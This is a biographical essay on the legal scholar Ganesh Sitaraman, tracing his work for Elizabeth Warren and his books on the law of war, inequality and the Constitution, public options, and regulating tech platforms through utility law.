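# Ganesh Sitaraman: a professional biography

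## Legal training and first work for Elizabeth Warren, up to 2013

Ganesh Sitaraman is an American legal scholar who teaches at Vanderbilt Law School in Nashville, Tennessee, and directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy research centre there. He has written or co-written six books, according to The Century Foundation, a think tank where he is a trustee. He advised the Massachusetts senator Elizabeth Warren on and off from 2008 to her 2020 presidential campaign. People who work on AI policy read him because he treats the AI industry as a problem of market structure and public power. In his view, the law of railways, banks and power companies already offers much that is useful for dealing with it.

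Two terms recur in that work, political economy and antimonopoly. Political economy is the study of how economic and political power shape each other. For example, rich firms influence laws, which in turn affect which firms get rich. Antimonopoly is policy against concentrated private power. It includes antitrust law, which restrains cartels, mergers and monopolists, as well as regulation, industrial policy and services the government provides itself. Sitaraman came to these subjects indirectly, as his first book was about the law of war.

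### Education

Sitaraman earned an A.B. in government from Harvard College in 2004, a master's degree in political thought from Emmanuel College, Cambridge, in 2005 and a J.D. from Harvard Law School in 2008. As a law student, he was book reviews and essays chair of the *Harvard Law Review* and executive policy editor of the *Harvard Law and Policy Review*. The degree dates come from ExpertFile, a directory of academics, which lists the Cambridge degree under law; Vanderbilt University's *Ganesh Sitaraman* gives the subject as political thought.

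In these years Sitaraman and Pete Buttigieg, a friend from Harvard College who later ran for president, came up with the Democratic Renaissance Project, a discussion group for young Democrats who were unhappy with their party. The fullest account, NPR Illinois' *Pete Buttigieg Spent His Younger Days Pushing Democrats Off Middle Ground*, is based on interviews with members of the branch at Oxford, where Buttigieg arrived in 2005. Sitaraman belonged to the other branch, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. At Oxford a dozen or so friends met every week or two in college common rooms or a pub, took turns introducing a topic and sometimes shared the work of political theorists. They disliked the "Third Way", Bill Clinton's mixture of centrist economics and progressive social ideas. Buttigieg recalled that they spent much of their time studying the American right, which in their view had built a stronger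 relationship between ideas and politics than anyone else.

Members kept meeting once a year after most of them had returned to the United States. At one meeting they predicted that the country's politics in ten years would involve worse income inequality and more tribalism. The group gradually stopped meeting around 2010. Its members never agreed on an ideology, so Sitaraman's participation is weak evidence of what he believed at the time.

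Warren, then a professor and bankruptcy expert, taught Sitaraman's Contracts class, and he dates his admiration for her to the first day of law school. In an interview for Vanderbilt Law School's *Ganesh Sitaraman*, he said her refusal to believe that people are "at the mercy of forces that are bigger than ourselves" resonated with him, as did her confidence that they can decide together how they want to live. By 2006 the two had published an article with the economist Sandy Baum on linking college with public service.

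### The Congressional Oversight Panel

His first job for Warren arose from the financial crisis. In October 2008 Congress passed the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act, which created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) and set aside $700 billion for the Treasury to buy "troubled assets", chiefly mortgage-related securities that had lost much of their value. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act* lists those Congress assigned to oversee the money, including an oversight board, a special inspector general, the Comptroller General as a second auditor, and a Congressional Oversight Panel. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, invited Warren to work on the panel in November 2008, according to a Cato Institute review of her memoir, and she became its chair.

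The panel had five members and worked mainly through public reports. It had to tell Congress how the Treasury was using its powers, what the purchases did to financial markets, whether the programme made those markets more transparent and whether it reduced foreclosures. In its first report, in December 2008, the panel asked the Treasury ten basic questions, or 45 counting the subsidiary ones. The Treasury replied with a 13-page letter. In its second report, *Accountability for the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2009), the panel set out its questions and the replies in a grid, so that anyone could see which questions the Treasury had skipped.

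The panel complained that it still did not know what the banks were doing with the money. The law did not require them to report this, but the Treasury could have made reporting a condition of the funding, and it had just attached detailed conditions to its loans to the car makers. The panel also doubted that the Treasury could tell which banks were "healthy", because Citigroup had received $25 billion under the programme for healthy banks and needed another $20 billion about two months later. The panel saw no evidence that any TARP money had gone to prevent avoidable foreclosures. One member, the Republican congressman Jeb Hensarling, did not approve the report. Later that month the panel issued a special report on regulation, which it announced in *COP Report: Modernizing the American Financial Regulatory System*. The special report blamed twenty-five years of deregulation for the return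 of the booms and busts that Depression-era reforms had prevented for half a century.

Sitaraman served that winter as special advisor to the panel, according to Vanderbilt Law School's notice of his later appointment, *Ganesh Sitaraman joins Vanderbilt's law faculty as an assistant professor*. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, described him as an adviser to Warren herself in a 2013 press release, *Ganesh Sitaraman, Former Policy Director and Senior Counsel to Elizabeth Warren*. Neither institution specified which reports he worked on, so crediting him with any of these arguments would be a guess. At an age when most lawyers are junior associates, the post gave him a close view of a dispute over what the public may ask of private firms in return for its money.

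### Kabul, a clerkship and Vanderbilt

After law school, Sitaraman stayed at Harvard as the Public Law Fellow and later also became a lecturer. He joined a programme on state-building and human rights in Afghanistan and Pakistan at the university's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. In the summer of 2009 he went to Kabul as a research fellow at the Counterinsurgency Training Center, a military school at Camp Julien. Vanderbilt Law School says he was among the first civilian academics to do research there. He clerked in 2010–11 for Stephen F. Williams, a judge on the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal regulation.

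Vanderbilt Law School hired Sitaraman as an assistant professor in 2011, apparently as an expert on war and international law. Lisa Bressman, the associate dean for academic affairs, singled out those fields when she welcomed him. She also expected him to make major contributions in administrative and regulatory law, and he later did. The school announced that he would first take a year's leave for government service, but he was away until 2013, as his biography on the legal blog Take Care confirms. He spent that time working for Warren.

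### *The Counterinsurgent's Constitution*

The book that grew out of Sitaraman's time in Kabul is about wars in which insurgents live among civilians and depend on them for recruits, shelter and information. Killing insurgents does not end such a war if it produces more of them. For this reason, after the "surge" of American troops in Iraq, the United States adopted a strategy of protecting the population and winning its support for the government.

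In *Counterinsurgency, the War on Terror, and the Laws of War* (2009), Sitaraman complained that military thinkers had written a great deal about this change and legal scholars almost nothing. He argued that the laws of war assume armies win by killing or capturing enemy fighters, and limit how they may do so. Because counterinsurgents are trying to win over the population instead, he concluded, the rules no longer match what soldiers are doing.

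The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If victory means destroying the enemy's forces, killing an enemy commander is the advantage, and bystanders' deaths are a separate harm that the army must weigh for reasons of humanity. But when the army needs to win over the bystanders' village, their deaths also reduce the advantage, because the survivors may start helping the insurgents. An air strike that looked defensible when the aim was to destroy the enemy's forces may then offer no military advantage.

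Heavy firepower protects troops and usually helps them win a conventional battle, but in a crowded town it can lose them the local support they came to win. In his abstract for the book (2013), Sitaraman asks how far an army should protect itself when doing so causes civilian casualties, whom the military may attack with drones, and how to negotiate with the Taliban.

According to IIT Chicago-Kent College of Law's summary of *The Counterinsurgent's Constitution*, Sitaraman argues that following the laws of war is strategically as well as morally beneficial, and that law and counterinsurgency reinforce one another. He disagrees with the common view among lawyers and soldiers that these laws are constraints an army accepts for the sake of decency.

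Changing the aim of the war also brings in a lot of law unrelated to targeting. An army that only has to defeat another army can leave trials, amnesties and courts to whoever governs afterwards. A counterinsurgent has to deal with them during the fighting, since insurgents need a reason to lay down their arms and villagers need a reason to trust the government's judges. Most of the book is therefore not about combat. The chapter list in BookCurl's *Counterinsurgents Constitution* has two chapters on the laws of war, two on the passage from war to peace and three on rebuilding order, with titles such as "Transitional Justice as Lawfare" and "Warfighting as Villagebuilding". Transitional justice is how a society deals with the crimes of a conflict, and lawfare is the use of law as an instrument of war. The reviewer for Military Review's *The Counterinsurgent's Constitution* (2015) took the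 central theme to be that legitimacy, law and war depend on each other. The counterinsurgent has to attend to all three at once to hand over to the national government, its police and its courts, and leave.

If a commander stops focusing on the population and goes back to hunting individual insurgents, the moral reason to obey the law still holds, but the claim that obedience helps win the war needs a new defence. It is also uncertain whether foreigners can build the order that the last three chapters describe. The reviewer for Military Review remarked on how difficult the book's principles would be to achieve, and the Taliban's return to power in 2021 strengthens that point.

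Reviewers still liked the book. Military Review strongly recommended it, but said its concepts were "not new", only unfamiliar to Western armies used to conventional war and quick results. Isha Mehmood called it the first book to connect counterinsurgency strategy with the laws of war, in a New York University law journal review quoted in Firstpost's *With a new book, Ganesh Sitaraman is primed to be key contender*. They can both be right, since counterinsurgency theory was decades old by then and Sitaraman added the legal analysis. *CHOICE*, a review magazine for academic libraries, found the book "comprehensive and readable", according to the bookseller's page Abbey's' *The Counterinsurgent's Constitution*. The page also carries praise from John Nagl, a well-known writer on counterinsurgency, and from Jack Goldsmith of Harvard Law School, who called the book the "definitive normative account"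 of the doctrine. Nagl's and Goldsmith's endorsements help to sell the book and deserve less weight than the reviews. In 2013 the book won the Palmer Civil Liberties Prize, which IIT Chicago-Kent gives for scholarship on the tension between civil liberties and national security.

Biographies differ on the book's year of publication. According to IIT Chicago-Kent College of Law, Oxford University Press published it in December 2012, and BookCurl gives the day as 6 December. The heading of Ambrose's (2015) review of *The Counterinsurgent's Constitution* gives 2013. Publishers often put the next year's date on books released in December, which would explain the difference.

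### Warren's 2012 campaign and the Senate

Massachusetts elected Warren to the Senate on 6 November 2012, a month before the book came out (Elizabeth Warren's Senate office, *U.S. Senator Elizabeth Warren*). Sitaraman had been the campaign's policy director, and in his interview with Vanderbilt Law School after his return he described working on the campaign as "a 24/7 job". He said that across the campaign and the Senate office he worked on health and education, foreign policy, banking and finance, and energy and the environment. He also helped the press team answer journalists' questions, helped prepare for debates, wrote speeches and assisted with strategy.

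This list of subjects does not link him to any one policy, and reporting from the time does not help much. When Warren announced her first Senate appointments, Roll Call's *Shop Talk* (2012) named Mindy Myers as chief of staff, Dan Geldon as her deputy and Roger Lau as state director, but did not mention Sitaraman. There is therefore no good reason to attribute a particular bill or position of Warren's in these years to him. On household debt and the banks, she probably influenced him more than he influenced her, since she was advising a national commission on bankruptcy law in the 1990s, before he had started college.

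Warren took her seat in the Senate in January 2013, and Sitaraman followed her there as senior counsel, but he was back at Vanderbilt by that summer. In August the Center for American Progress also made him a senior fellow, to work on issues ranging from economics to national security. He told Vanderbilt Law School that he wanted to keep working in both academia and government, because he could take on hard questions as a scholar and learn in government where progress was possible. When asked which problems in public law needed new thinking, he still mentioned drone strikes alongside banks that are "too big to fail".

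## Books on inequality and democracy, and the 2020 campaign

After returning to Vanderbilt in 2013, Sitaraman moved from the law of war to economic inequality and its effect on American government. In Vanderbilt Magazine's *Constitutional Crisis* (2017), an interview about the resulting book, he attributed the change to his long study of constitutional history and his years working with Warren on the economic troubles of the middle class. He said he had come back to academia soon after the crash and the recession, and wondered what earlier Americans had thought about inequality.

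He kept his senior fellowship at the Center for American Progress while working at Vanderbilt, and in 2016 he taught as a visitor at Yale Law School. In 2018 he won an Andrew Carnegie Fellowship. According to Vanderbilt University's *Sitaraman named Carnegie Fellow to support research into democracy* (2018), the Carnegie Corporation chose 31 fellows from 270 nominees that year. The corporation gave him $200,000 for research on public options, the subject of his 2019 book with Anne Alstott.

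### Economic power in constitutional theory

Sitaraman presented his argument to general readers in *America's Post-Crash Constitution* (2014), a Politico Magazine essay, and to legal scholars in *The Puzzling Absence of Economic Power in Constitutional Theory* (2016), a Cornell Law Review article. The article opens with political science research on whose preferences become law, which compared typical Americans with the wealthy, usually defined as the top tenth by income. The majority's view had practically no effect when the two groups disagreed. When typical Americans did get their way, it was almost always because the wealthy wanted the same thing, which the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page call "democracy by coincidence".

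Executives make up less than 10% of the population, but almost 74% of the economic organisations active in Washington represent them. Only 1.1% represent blue-collar workers, who make up 24% of the population. Fewer than 2% of members of Congress had working-class jobs before entering public life. Sitaraman acknowledged that political scientists had not agreed on exactly how money turns into influence.

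He complained that constitutional theorists ignored these findings when debating reforms. Many of them object, for example, that small states have as many senators as large ones. Sitaraman replied that the rich would still dominate a Senate based on population. He traced the neglect partly to the New Deal, after which hardly anyone disputed that government may regulate the economy. Constitutional scholars moved on to race, gender and civil rights, and left economic power to specialists in fields such as campaign finance.

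Sitaraman was cautious about remedies. A legislature that the wealthy dominate is unlikely to curb them. If the law closes one channel of influence, the wealthy tend to find another, and extra procedures for public participation often favour those who can afford to navigate them. A society that is still fairly equal could act early by writing into its constitution very high taxes on the richest that take effect automatically once inequality of wealth passes a certain level. Later legislators would not have to vote for a tax that their donors opposed. But the drafters would have to guess, perhaps decades ahead, how the wealthy would be using their influence. Sitaraman concluded that reformers would need several imperfect measures at once.

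### *The Crisis of the Middle-Class Constitution*

The book, which Knopf published in 2017, gives the history behind this argument. It starts with the old problem that in a country with a few rich people and many poor ones, the rich tend to oppress the poor, the poor want to seize the wealth of the rich, and their conflict can bring down the government. In Sitaraman's account, Rome, Florence, Venice and England assumed this conflict was permanent and designed their institutions around it, giving each class a share in governing and a check on the other. Rome had tribunes, who came from outside the patrician class and protected the common people. England gave the lords one chamber of Parliament and the commoners the other. Sitaraman calls these class warfare constitutions.

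Aristotle saw another possibility, that a large group in the middle would make a state more stable. The seventeenth-century English writer James Harrington argued that power follows property, so if a few people own most of a country they will end up ruling it, and a republic can last only if property is widely spread. Sitaraman calls a constitution that relies on this condition a middle-class constitution. He defines the middle class as everyone who is neither extremely rich nor extremely poor, which is so broad that one reviewer, quoted in Book Marks' *The Crisis of the Middle Class Constitution*, asked what had happened to the working class.

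Sitaraman argues that the United States has a middle-class constitution. In *How the Disappearing Middle Class Threatens Our Democracy* (2017), an excerpt from his book, he points out that the federal Constitution of 1787 reserves no office for the rich or the poor. The framers knew how to write such provisions, since Americans had put them into state constitutions only a few years earlier. Sitaraman explains that Americans of the time believed their country was unusually equal, and he says economic historians have largely confirmed this. The country had no nobility and no feudal past, and a white man without property could go west and farm. When the news site WhoWhatWhy asked whether the framers had chosen this design or had simply failed to imagine today's inequality, he said it was a combination of the two.

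He also thinks the Constitution helped ordinary people directly. In the depression of the 1780s, states were taxing farmers who had trouble finding gold and silver to pay with. In *The Crisis of the Middle-Class Constitution*, a review for VoegelinView, the political scientist Lee Trepanier explains that the Constitution moved tariffs from the states to Congress, which could now raise money at the ports to pay the public debt. Merchants and buyers of luxuries carried more of the cost, creditors got their money, and the states could lower farmers' taxes.

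If a country with a class warfare constitution becomes more unequal, the poor still have their tribunes. Americans have no equivalent, so once factories had replaced farms and the open land had run out, no institution existed specifically to stop the rich from turning their wealth into political power. Sitaraman describes two ways a republic can then end. The wealthy may slowly take over and govern for their own benefit as an oligarchy, or the people, unable to get help from ordinary politics, may turn to a demagogue who becomes a tyrant.

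Sitaraman thinks that Americans have pulled back from oligarchy before, most successfully in the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century. That era produced the Sixteenth Amendment of 1913, which secured Congress's power to tax incomes after the Supreme Court had struck down an income tax in 1895. He contrasts that era with the New Deal of the 1930s, which consisted mostly of ordinary statutes. Changing an amendment takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, while any later majority can weaken a statute. In 1947, for example, the Taft-Hartley Act cut back the rights that unions had won in 1935. According to a review in the magazine America, Sitaraman credits the New Deal's survival to a change of course by the Supreme Court, which had blocked several of the early measures.

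*A Billionaires’ Republic*, a long review of the book in The Nation, describes in more detail how the New Deal broke down. Sitaraman blames business leaders who joined Roosevelt's wartime administration and pushed the unions aside, and advisers who stopped trying to redistribute economic power and settled for growth and consumer spending.

The contrast with the Sixteenth Amendment is useful but weaker than it seems, because the amendment allows Congress to tax incomes without setting a rate. The top rate was above 90% for most of the 1950s and has since fallen to less than half of that, with no change to the amendment. Future majorities keep the power to tax incomes, but they still have to use it. The automatic tax in the 2016 article would have gone further.

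Most of the book's own proposals are statutes too, including stronger antitrust law, progressive taxes, financial regulation, more spending on education, and limits on lobbying and campaign money. The book also discusses a modern version of the Roman tribunes, which would bring part of the class warfare constitution to America. A lottery would pick 51 citizens from the bottom 90% by income, and each year they could veto one statute, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision.

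### The critics and his answers

The New York Times named the book one of its 100 notable books of 2017, and in 2018 the Boston University Law Review published five scholars' responses to it. In *Ganesh Sitaraman's Idealized American History*, the legal philosopher David Lyons (2018) objected that the founding "equality" left out most adults. Women, African Americans and Native Americans had no place in the political community for most of the country's history. The western land that was supposed to relieve inequality came from Native Americans through forced cessions and massacres, and slaveholders got a good deal of it.

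In the book, Sitaraman acknowledges the exclusions, but Lyons also offered another explanation for the republic's stability. In colonial Virginia, poor whites and poor blacks had together threatened the government. The colonial elite then wrote slavery into law and encouraged white supremacy, which divided the two groups. If Lyons is right, much of the stability that Sitaraman credits to the middle class came from racial hierarchy.

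Sitaraman gave three answers in his reply, *The Middle-Class Constitution* (2018). First, he had set out to describe what earlier Americans believed they were doing, not to judge them with hindsight. If they thought western land relieved inequality, that belief shaped their policies whether or not it was true. Second, he said the tradition can still inspire and guide people today, despite its limits. Third, he said its failures suggest a better way forward. After the Civil War, black Americans gained formal political and civil rights without economic justice, and he agreed with another of the five, the law professor K. Sabeel Rahman, that reformers should now pursue inclusion and economic change together.

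These answers defend the book well as a history of ideas, but they do not address Lyons's alternative explanation. Sitaraman's warning about the present depends on what actually held the republic together, and people's beliefs at the time cannot settle that.

The Constitution's silence about class is also a doubtful sign of equality. The document gives the vote in House elections to anyone who can vote for the larger chamber of their state legislature, and in 1787 most states still required voters to own property or pay taxes. The framers could therefore leave class out of the federal text and still keep many poor men from voting.

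Critics on the right think that Sitaraman misread the framers. Law & Liberty's *The Modern Constitution Empowers Redistribution, the Original One Not So Much*, a response to an op-ed of his, argues that the framers wanted to stop legislatures from imposing more equality, especially by cancelling debts. The Constitution's text gives this some support, since it forbids states to impair the obligation of contracts. The law professor Richard Epstein made a similar case from James Madison's *Federalist* No. 10. Sitaraman replied that the founders disagreed among themselves and he was describing one tradition among several. This is reasonable, but it makes his thesis more modest. It is easier to show that many founders thought a republic needed rough equality than that they built the Constitution on it.

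The same Law & Liberty piece points out that Congress already has all the power it needs to tax the rich more. Sitaraman would hardly deny this, but he worries that a Congress influenced by the wealthy will not use that power.

In *Hope and Fear for Democracy in America* (2018), the Yale law professor Daniel Markovits called the book "outstanding" but said that Sitaraman never really explains how the same Congress could pass his reforms. Sitaraman had raised this difficulty himself in the Cornell article, and he now answered it with examples from history. Crises such as the Great Depression have opened the way to major reform, and so have popular movements with leaders who wanted change, as in the Progressive Era. These examples show that reform can happen, but not how to bring it about. The reviewer for *The Nation* added that the gains Sitaraman most admires came partly out of bloody struggles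 in mines and factories. Sitaraman hopes to avoid such conflict through an alliance of liberal populists and reform-minded conservatives.

The economist and Nobel laureate Angus Deaton reviewed the book for The New York Times in March 2017. In a reprint, *Why inequality is a threat to governance* (2017), he called it a "fine book" and found its treatment of the Progressives perhaps the most original part. He was not persuaded that the return of a rational, public-spirited middle class would save the country, and he was unsure how to tell who belongs to it. He noted that European countries without a middle-class constitution face some of the same threats, although more from autocracy than from plutocracy, which he thought their constitutions might have helped them resist.

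Markovits writes that wealth is as unequal in Switzerland and Denmark as in the United States, but the rich do not dominate politics there in the same way. He uses this comparison against the socialist view that economics determines politics. It also challenges the claim, which some may read in Sitaraman, that inequality of wealth by itself ruins a republic. Rules on parties, campaigns and lobbying may matter more than the book's title suggests.

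In VoegelinView, Trepanier wrote that the book's main weakness was its list of remedies. He found them typical of progressives and unlikely to affect globalisation and technology, which he considered the main causes of the middle class's decline. He suggested tariffs and antitrust action against the technology monopolies. The book already calls for stronger antitrust law, so his second suggestion is closer to Sitaraman's position than he made it sound.

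### *The Great Democracy*

In *The Great Democracy* (2019), Sitaraman turned from the Constitution to the ideas that politicians of both parties take for granted. He divides American politics since the 1930s into a liberal era, from the New Deal to the 1970s, when both parties accepted a large role for government in the economy, and a neoliberal era that followed, when both trusted markets.

Sitaraman uses "neoliberalism" to mean an ideology of deregulation, privatisation, freer trade and austerity, along with tax cuts for the rich. In his earlier reply to the Boston University critics, he wrote that neoliberal policies had increased inequality, led to the crash of 2008, let a few firms dominate almost every industry, weakened unions and allowed private interests to capture government. He also argued that deregulation can make people less free. For example, employers use non-compete clauses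 to stop workers from taking better jobs, and companies make people give up their right to go to court.

How much of this resulted from policy is debatable. The Nation's reviewer of the earlier book observed that the widely shared growth of the post-war decades ended nearly everywhere. American legislation cannot fully explain that, though other governments adopted similar policies.

Sitaraman thinks the neoliberal era is collapsing and sees two main possible successors. One is what he calls nationalist oligarchy, in which leaders run the system for the rich and use nationalism to win popular support. The other is the "great democracy" of the book's title, in which ordinary people have both economic and political power. He wants a change on the scale of the New Deal and rejects a return to the politics that preceded Donald Trump. He took up the subject of oligarchy again in a 2026 essay on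 foreign policy.

His proposals include breaking up monopolies, expanding health care, acting on climate change, removing obstacles to voting and creating a national service programme. He would also restructure the Supreme Court and end the filibuster, which lets 41 of the 100 senators block most bills. Without these last two changes, a minority in the Senate or a hostile Court could stop the rest.

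### The 2020 campaign

The book came out while Warren and Buttigieg were competing for the Democratic presidential nomination. Sitaraman was a senior adviser to Warren's campaign, according to The Century Foundation. Emma Goldberg's 2020 New York Times profile, *A Scholar of Democracy Gets a 2020 Lab for His Ideas*, calls him a senior adviser in one place and an "informal adviser" in another.

Goldberg presented the race as a public version of the arguments Sitaraman and Buttigieg had been having with friends since college. Warren promised "structural change", which meant changing the rules and institutions that determine who has power. Buttigieg had been moving towards the centre since October 2019, and Goldberg saw his approach as very different from the "hardball" progressive politics in Sitaraman's book. Morgan Ricks, a Vanderbilt colleague who talked with Sitaraman almost daily, told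 Goldberg that Sitaraman was "a structural thinker in the same way Warren is".

Two reviewers also presented the book's thesis as close to Warren's programme, and Buttigieg as standing for new policies within the existing system. Ari Berman reviewed it alongside a book by Lawrence Lessig for The New York Times in December 2019, and highlighted Sitaraman's claim that a rigged economy had produced rigged politics. The political scientist Jacob Hacker reviewed it for The Washington Post in late March 2020, after Warren and Buttigieg had both left the race.

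The comparison is a little too simple, because Buttigieg also proposed major structural change. According to the Times profile, Warren campaigned on ending the filibuster and breaking up monopolies, but Buttigieg took up two of the book's other ideas, restructuring the Supreme Court and national service.

Sitaraman's work as an adviser to Warren is well documented, as is the overlap between her platform and his book. Goldberg also reported that he played a "key role" in the campaign, but she did not name any plan that he wrote or any position that Warren took because of him, so his effect on particular policies can only be inferred. The overlap is weak evidence of that effect. Warren had been his teacher and then his employer, and either could have got the ideas from the other. Many other Democrats were also calling for an end to the filibuster by 2020, and Buttigieg's platform overlapped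 with the book too, even though Sitaraman was working for Warren.

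## Public options, utility law and the founding of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator

During the presidential campaign Sitaraman also published *The Public Option* (2019), written with Anne Alstott, a Yale law professor who works on taxation and social welfare. They argue that government should provide more services itself. They define a public option as a good or service that government offers free or at a set, affordable price to everyone eligible, alongside private sellers. Most Americans know the phrase from the health care debates of 2007–10, when Democrats considered a public insurance plan that people could choose to buy. Sitaraman and Alstott cite public libraries as an existing example, since anyone can borrow a book or buy it from a shop. They propose adding public child care, basic bank accounts at post offices and a public retirement account on top of Social Security.

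They mainly criticize the usual alternative, in which government uses vouchers or tax breaks to help people buy from private firms. Vanessa Williamson, in *Public Futility*, an otherwise harsh review, thought this criticism was the sharpest part of the book. Tax breaks for retirement saving, for example, go largely to wealthy people who would have saved anyway. Subsidies are also hard to set at the right level, and they do little where the service is already scarce.

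The post office is one of their examples. The Postal Service delivers to every address in the country, and a stamp costs the same whether the letter is going across the street or to a village in Alaska. FedEx and UPS choose what to offer and can charge extra for remote places. Customers who want faster service can pay them for it, and those who find them too expensive can use the Postal Service, whose prices also limit what the private carriers can charge. The example fits parcels better than letters, because the Postal Service has a legal monopoly on most ordinary letters.

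In an interview with Robert Kuttner, co-editor of The American Prospect, Sitaraman and his co-author explained when they would choose something other than a public option. If a market is competitive and works well, and the product is not something everyone needs for moral or democratic reasons, they would police bad actors and subsidise people who cannot afford it. For electricity, water and sewers, they prefer a single provider, either public or closely regulated, because a second set of pipes or power lines would be very expensive. They favour public options where people need a service and competition is possible, but private sellers leave many of them out. They suggested one for broadband because almost a quarter of rural Americans could not get even a moderate-speed connection.

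The standard objection to public options is that a public seller can drive out private ones. If taxpayers cover its losses, it can charge less than any firm that has to cover its own costs, and customers may be left with a government service that has no competitors. Sitaraman and Alstott think a public seller instead pushes private firms to improve, and that the government will learn of problems with its own service when dissatisfied customers go elsewhere. This is a good answer when the public seller charges roughly what the service costs, but it is weaker when the service is free, since few private schools, for example, compete with free public ones on price.

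Kuttner worried that the firms would cripple the public seller instead. Private carriers had already persuaded Congress to limit the Postal Service's ability to innovate. The authors replied that public options are simple and visible, so voters defend them, as they defend Social Security and Medicare. But the Postal Service is just as visible, so visibility seems to protect a service better from abolition than from restrictions that few voters notice.

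Williamson criticizes the idea that people leaving a public option provides useful feedback. When courts integrated the public schools, many white families moved their children to private ones. She argues that public services often get worse when the wealthy leave, because the people with the most political influence no longer use them. Sitaraman and Alstott acknowledge the danger of segregation, but she finds no remedy for it in their book. She thinks the remedies that work, such as redrawing school boundaries, are compulsory. Her objection is strongest for schools, where classmates are part of what a family chooses, and weaker for bank accounts.

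### Two essays on technology companies

Kuttner also asked why there should not be a public competitor to Google or Facebook. The authors doubted that a social network is an essential service, and a government network that limited speech would raise First Amendment problems. They referred him to Sitaraman's argument that parts of these companies resemble utilities.

Sitaraman had first set out that argument in April 2018, in *Regulating Tech Platforms*, a paper for the Great Democracy Initiative, a policy group he co-founded. He gave a shorter version that November in *How to Regulate Tech Platforms*, an essay for The American Prospect. He wrote that part of the problem is that large platforms buy companies that might have become rivals, as Facebook did with Instagram. He argued that the antitrust agencies, which can block or undo such mergers, should do so more often.

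Antitrust law does less to restrain a company that runs a marketplace and also sells in it. Amazon can see that a small shop's winter scarves are selling well, make its own, put them at the top of the search results and move the shop's scarves to page ten. The European Union fined Google $2.7 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results.

Sitaraman took his solution from older law. Innkeepers once had to accept all travellers, because people on journeys of several weeks had nowhere else to sleep. In the telephone industry, the government kept the monopoly out of other businesses, made it treat customers alike and regulated its charges. Sitaraman proposed that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decide which companies are platforms, based on factors such as whether a service becomes more valuable as more people use it and whether its owner could shut others out.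 A designated platform would have to sell its other businesses and offer everyone the same terms, but price regulation could wait and might never be necessary.

Four months later Warren's campaign proposed much the same thing, a ban on large platforms owning businesses that trade on them. This is the Warren plan closest to something Sitaraman had already published. But the legal scholar Lina Khan was arguing for separation at about the same time, so Warren may have got the idea elsewhere.

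The essay mostly leaves out the proposal's drawbacks. Supermarkets also sell their own brands next to other companies' products, and shoppers often like the store brands because they are cheap. A complete ban would end Amazon's unfair search results, but it would also stop Amazon from selling its own cheap batteries.

By 2020 technology executives had a new argument against breaking up their companies. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned that Chinese companies would take over, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google's parent company, pointed to the technological rivalry with China. In *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (2020), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sitaraman argued that breaking up the companies would instead help national security. Apple made its phones in China, Microsoft had built a version of Windows for the Chinese government, and Google had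 worked on a search engine that would comply with Chinese censorship. China's policy is to share civilian technology with its military, so he thought American companies working there were probably helping the Chinese state. He argued that they were also giving it leverage over the United States, and that if the industry had many smaller companies, some would stay out of China.

Sitaraman admits that the reverse is possible. A monopolist with large profits can afford to give up the Chinese market, and small firms with thin margins may need it badly. He answers that the large companies have not given it up, which is true but does not show that smaller ones would. A smaller Apple would still have had strong reasons to assemble its phones where the factories and suppliers were.

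He also argues that competition produces more innovation than protecting a few national champions. Engineers at AT&T's Bell Labs developed recording devices in the 1930s that could have become answering machines, but managers held the devices back because they feared people would use the telephone less. Sitaraman replied to the objection that small companies cannot afford research on AI or quantum computing by saying that Facebook would still be huge without Instagram, and that the government itself should spend much more on research.

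The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, disagrees. According to ITIF's *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security* (2025), the five largest American technology companies spend over $150 billion a year on research and development, more than any country except the United States and China, and breaking them up would fragment that capacity. Much of the spending would continue after a break-up, since the separated companies would still have to compete. But if it fell sharply, Sitaraman's plan would need public money on a similar scale, and Congress would have to keep approving it.

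### The law of networks, platforms and utilities

The two essays borrow principles from railway and telephone law, which few law students still learned as one subject. In 2022 Sitaraman and three other law professors, Morgan Ricks, Shelley Welton and Lev Menand, published a casebook to revive the subject, which they call the law of networks, platforms and utilities, or NPU law. The first edition covers infrastructure industries from the post, railways and electricity to money, online marketplaces and internet search.

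The subject had once been central. Felix Frankfurter, later a Supreme Court justice, taught it at Harvard for nineteen years. Ricks, Sitaraman and colleagues explain in *Introduction to the Symposium on Networks, Platforms, and Utilities* that it nearly disappeared in the late twentieth century, during what Sitaraman calls the neoliberal era. Lawyers still studied banking, energy and telecoms, but separately, so those working on one industry rarely learned what had succeeded or failed in another.

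Four of the law's tools matter most for Sitaraman's later work. *Structural separation* bars a firm from owning businesses at two levels of a supply chain. In the early 1900s some American railways owned coal mines and could overcharge rival mines for transport or leave them waiting for wagons. Congress responded in 1906 by forbidding railways to carry most goods they produced themselves.

*Equal access* means that a company must serve everyone on the same terms. John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil got secret discounts from the railways, which made it hard for even well-run smaller refiners to compete. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 banned this kind of favouritism.

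*Rate regulation* limits what a company may charge, usually to its costs plus a reasonable profit. The basic formula is R = C + rB, where R is the revenue the company may collect, C is its yearly operating cost, B is the money it has invested and r is the rate of return the regulator allows. Suppose a telephone company has yearly costs of $50 million, has invested $100 million and may earn 8%. It can collect $58 million a year, or $58 from each of a million customers. But a company has little reason to cut costs that it can pass on to customers.

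*Interoperability* means that one company's system has to work with another's. In the early twentieth century, AT&T refused to connect many independent telephone companies to its long-distance lines. The independents' customers could not call other cities, so people had a reason to choose AT&T even where the independent company was better. In 1913, AT&T agreed to connect the independents as part of a settlement with the government.

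These tools differ from antitrust, which is meant to preserve competition. Ricks and colleagues say that NPU law deals mainly with industries that competition cannot regulate. The two approaches can conflict, as when American telephone policy eventually protected AT&T's monopoly in return for its duties to the public, an arrangement that an antitrust lawyer would normally try to prevent. Sitaraman's antimonopoly policy includes both, so he has to decide for each industry whether to restore competition or to accept a dominant company and supervise it.

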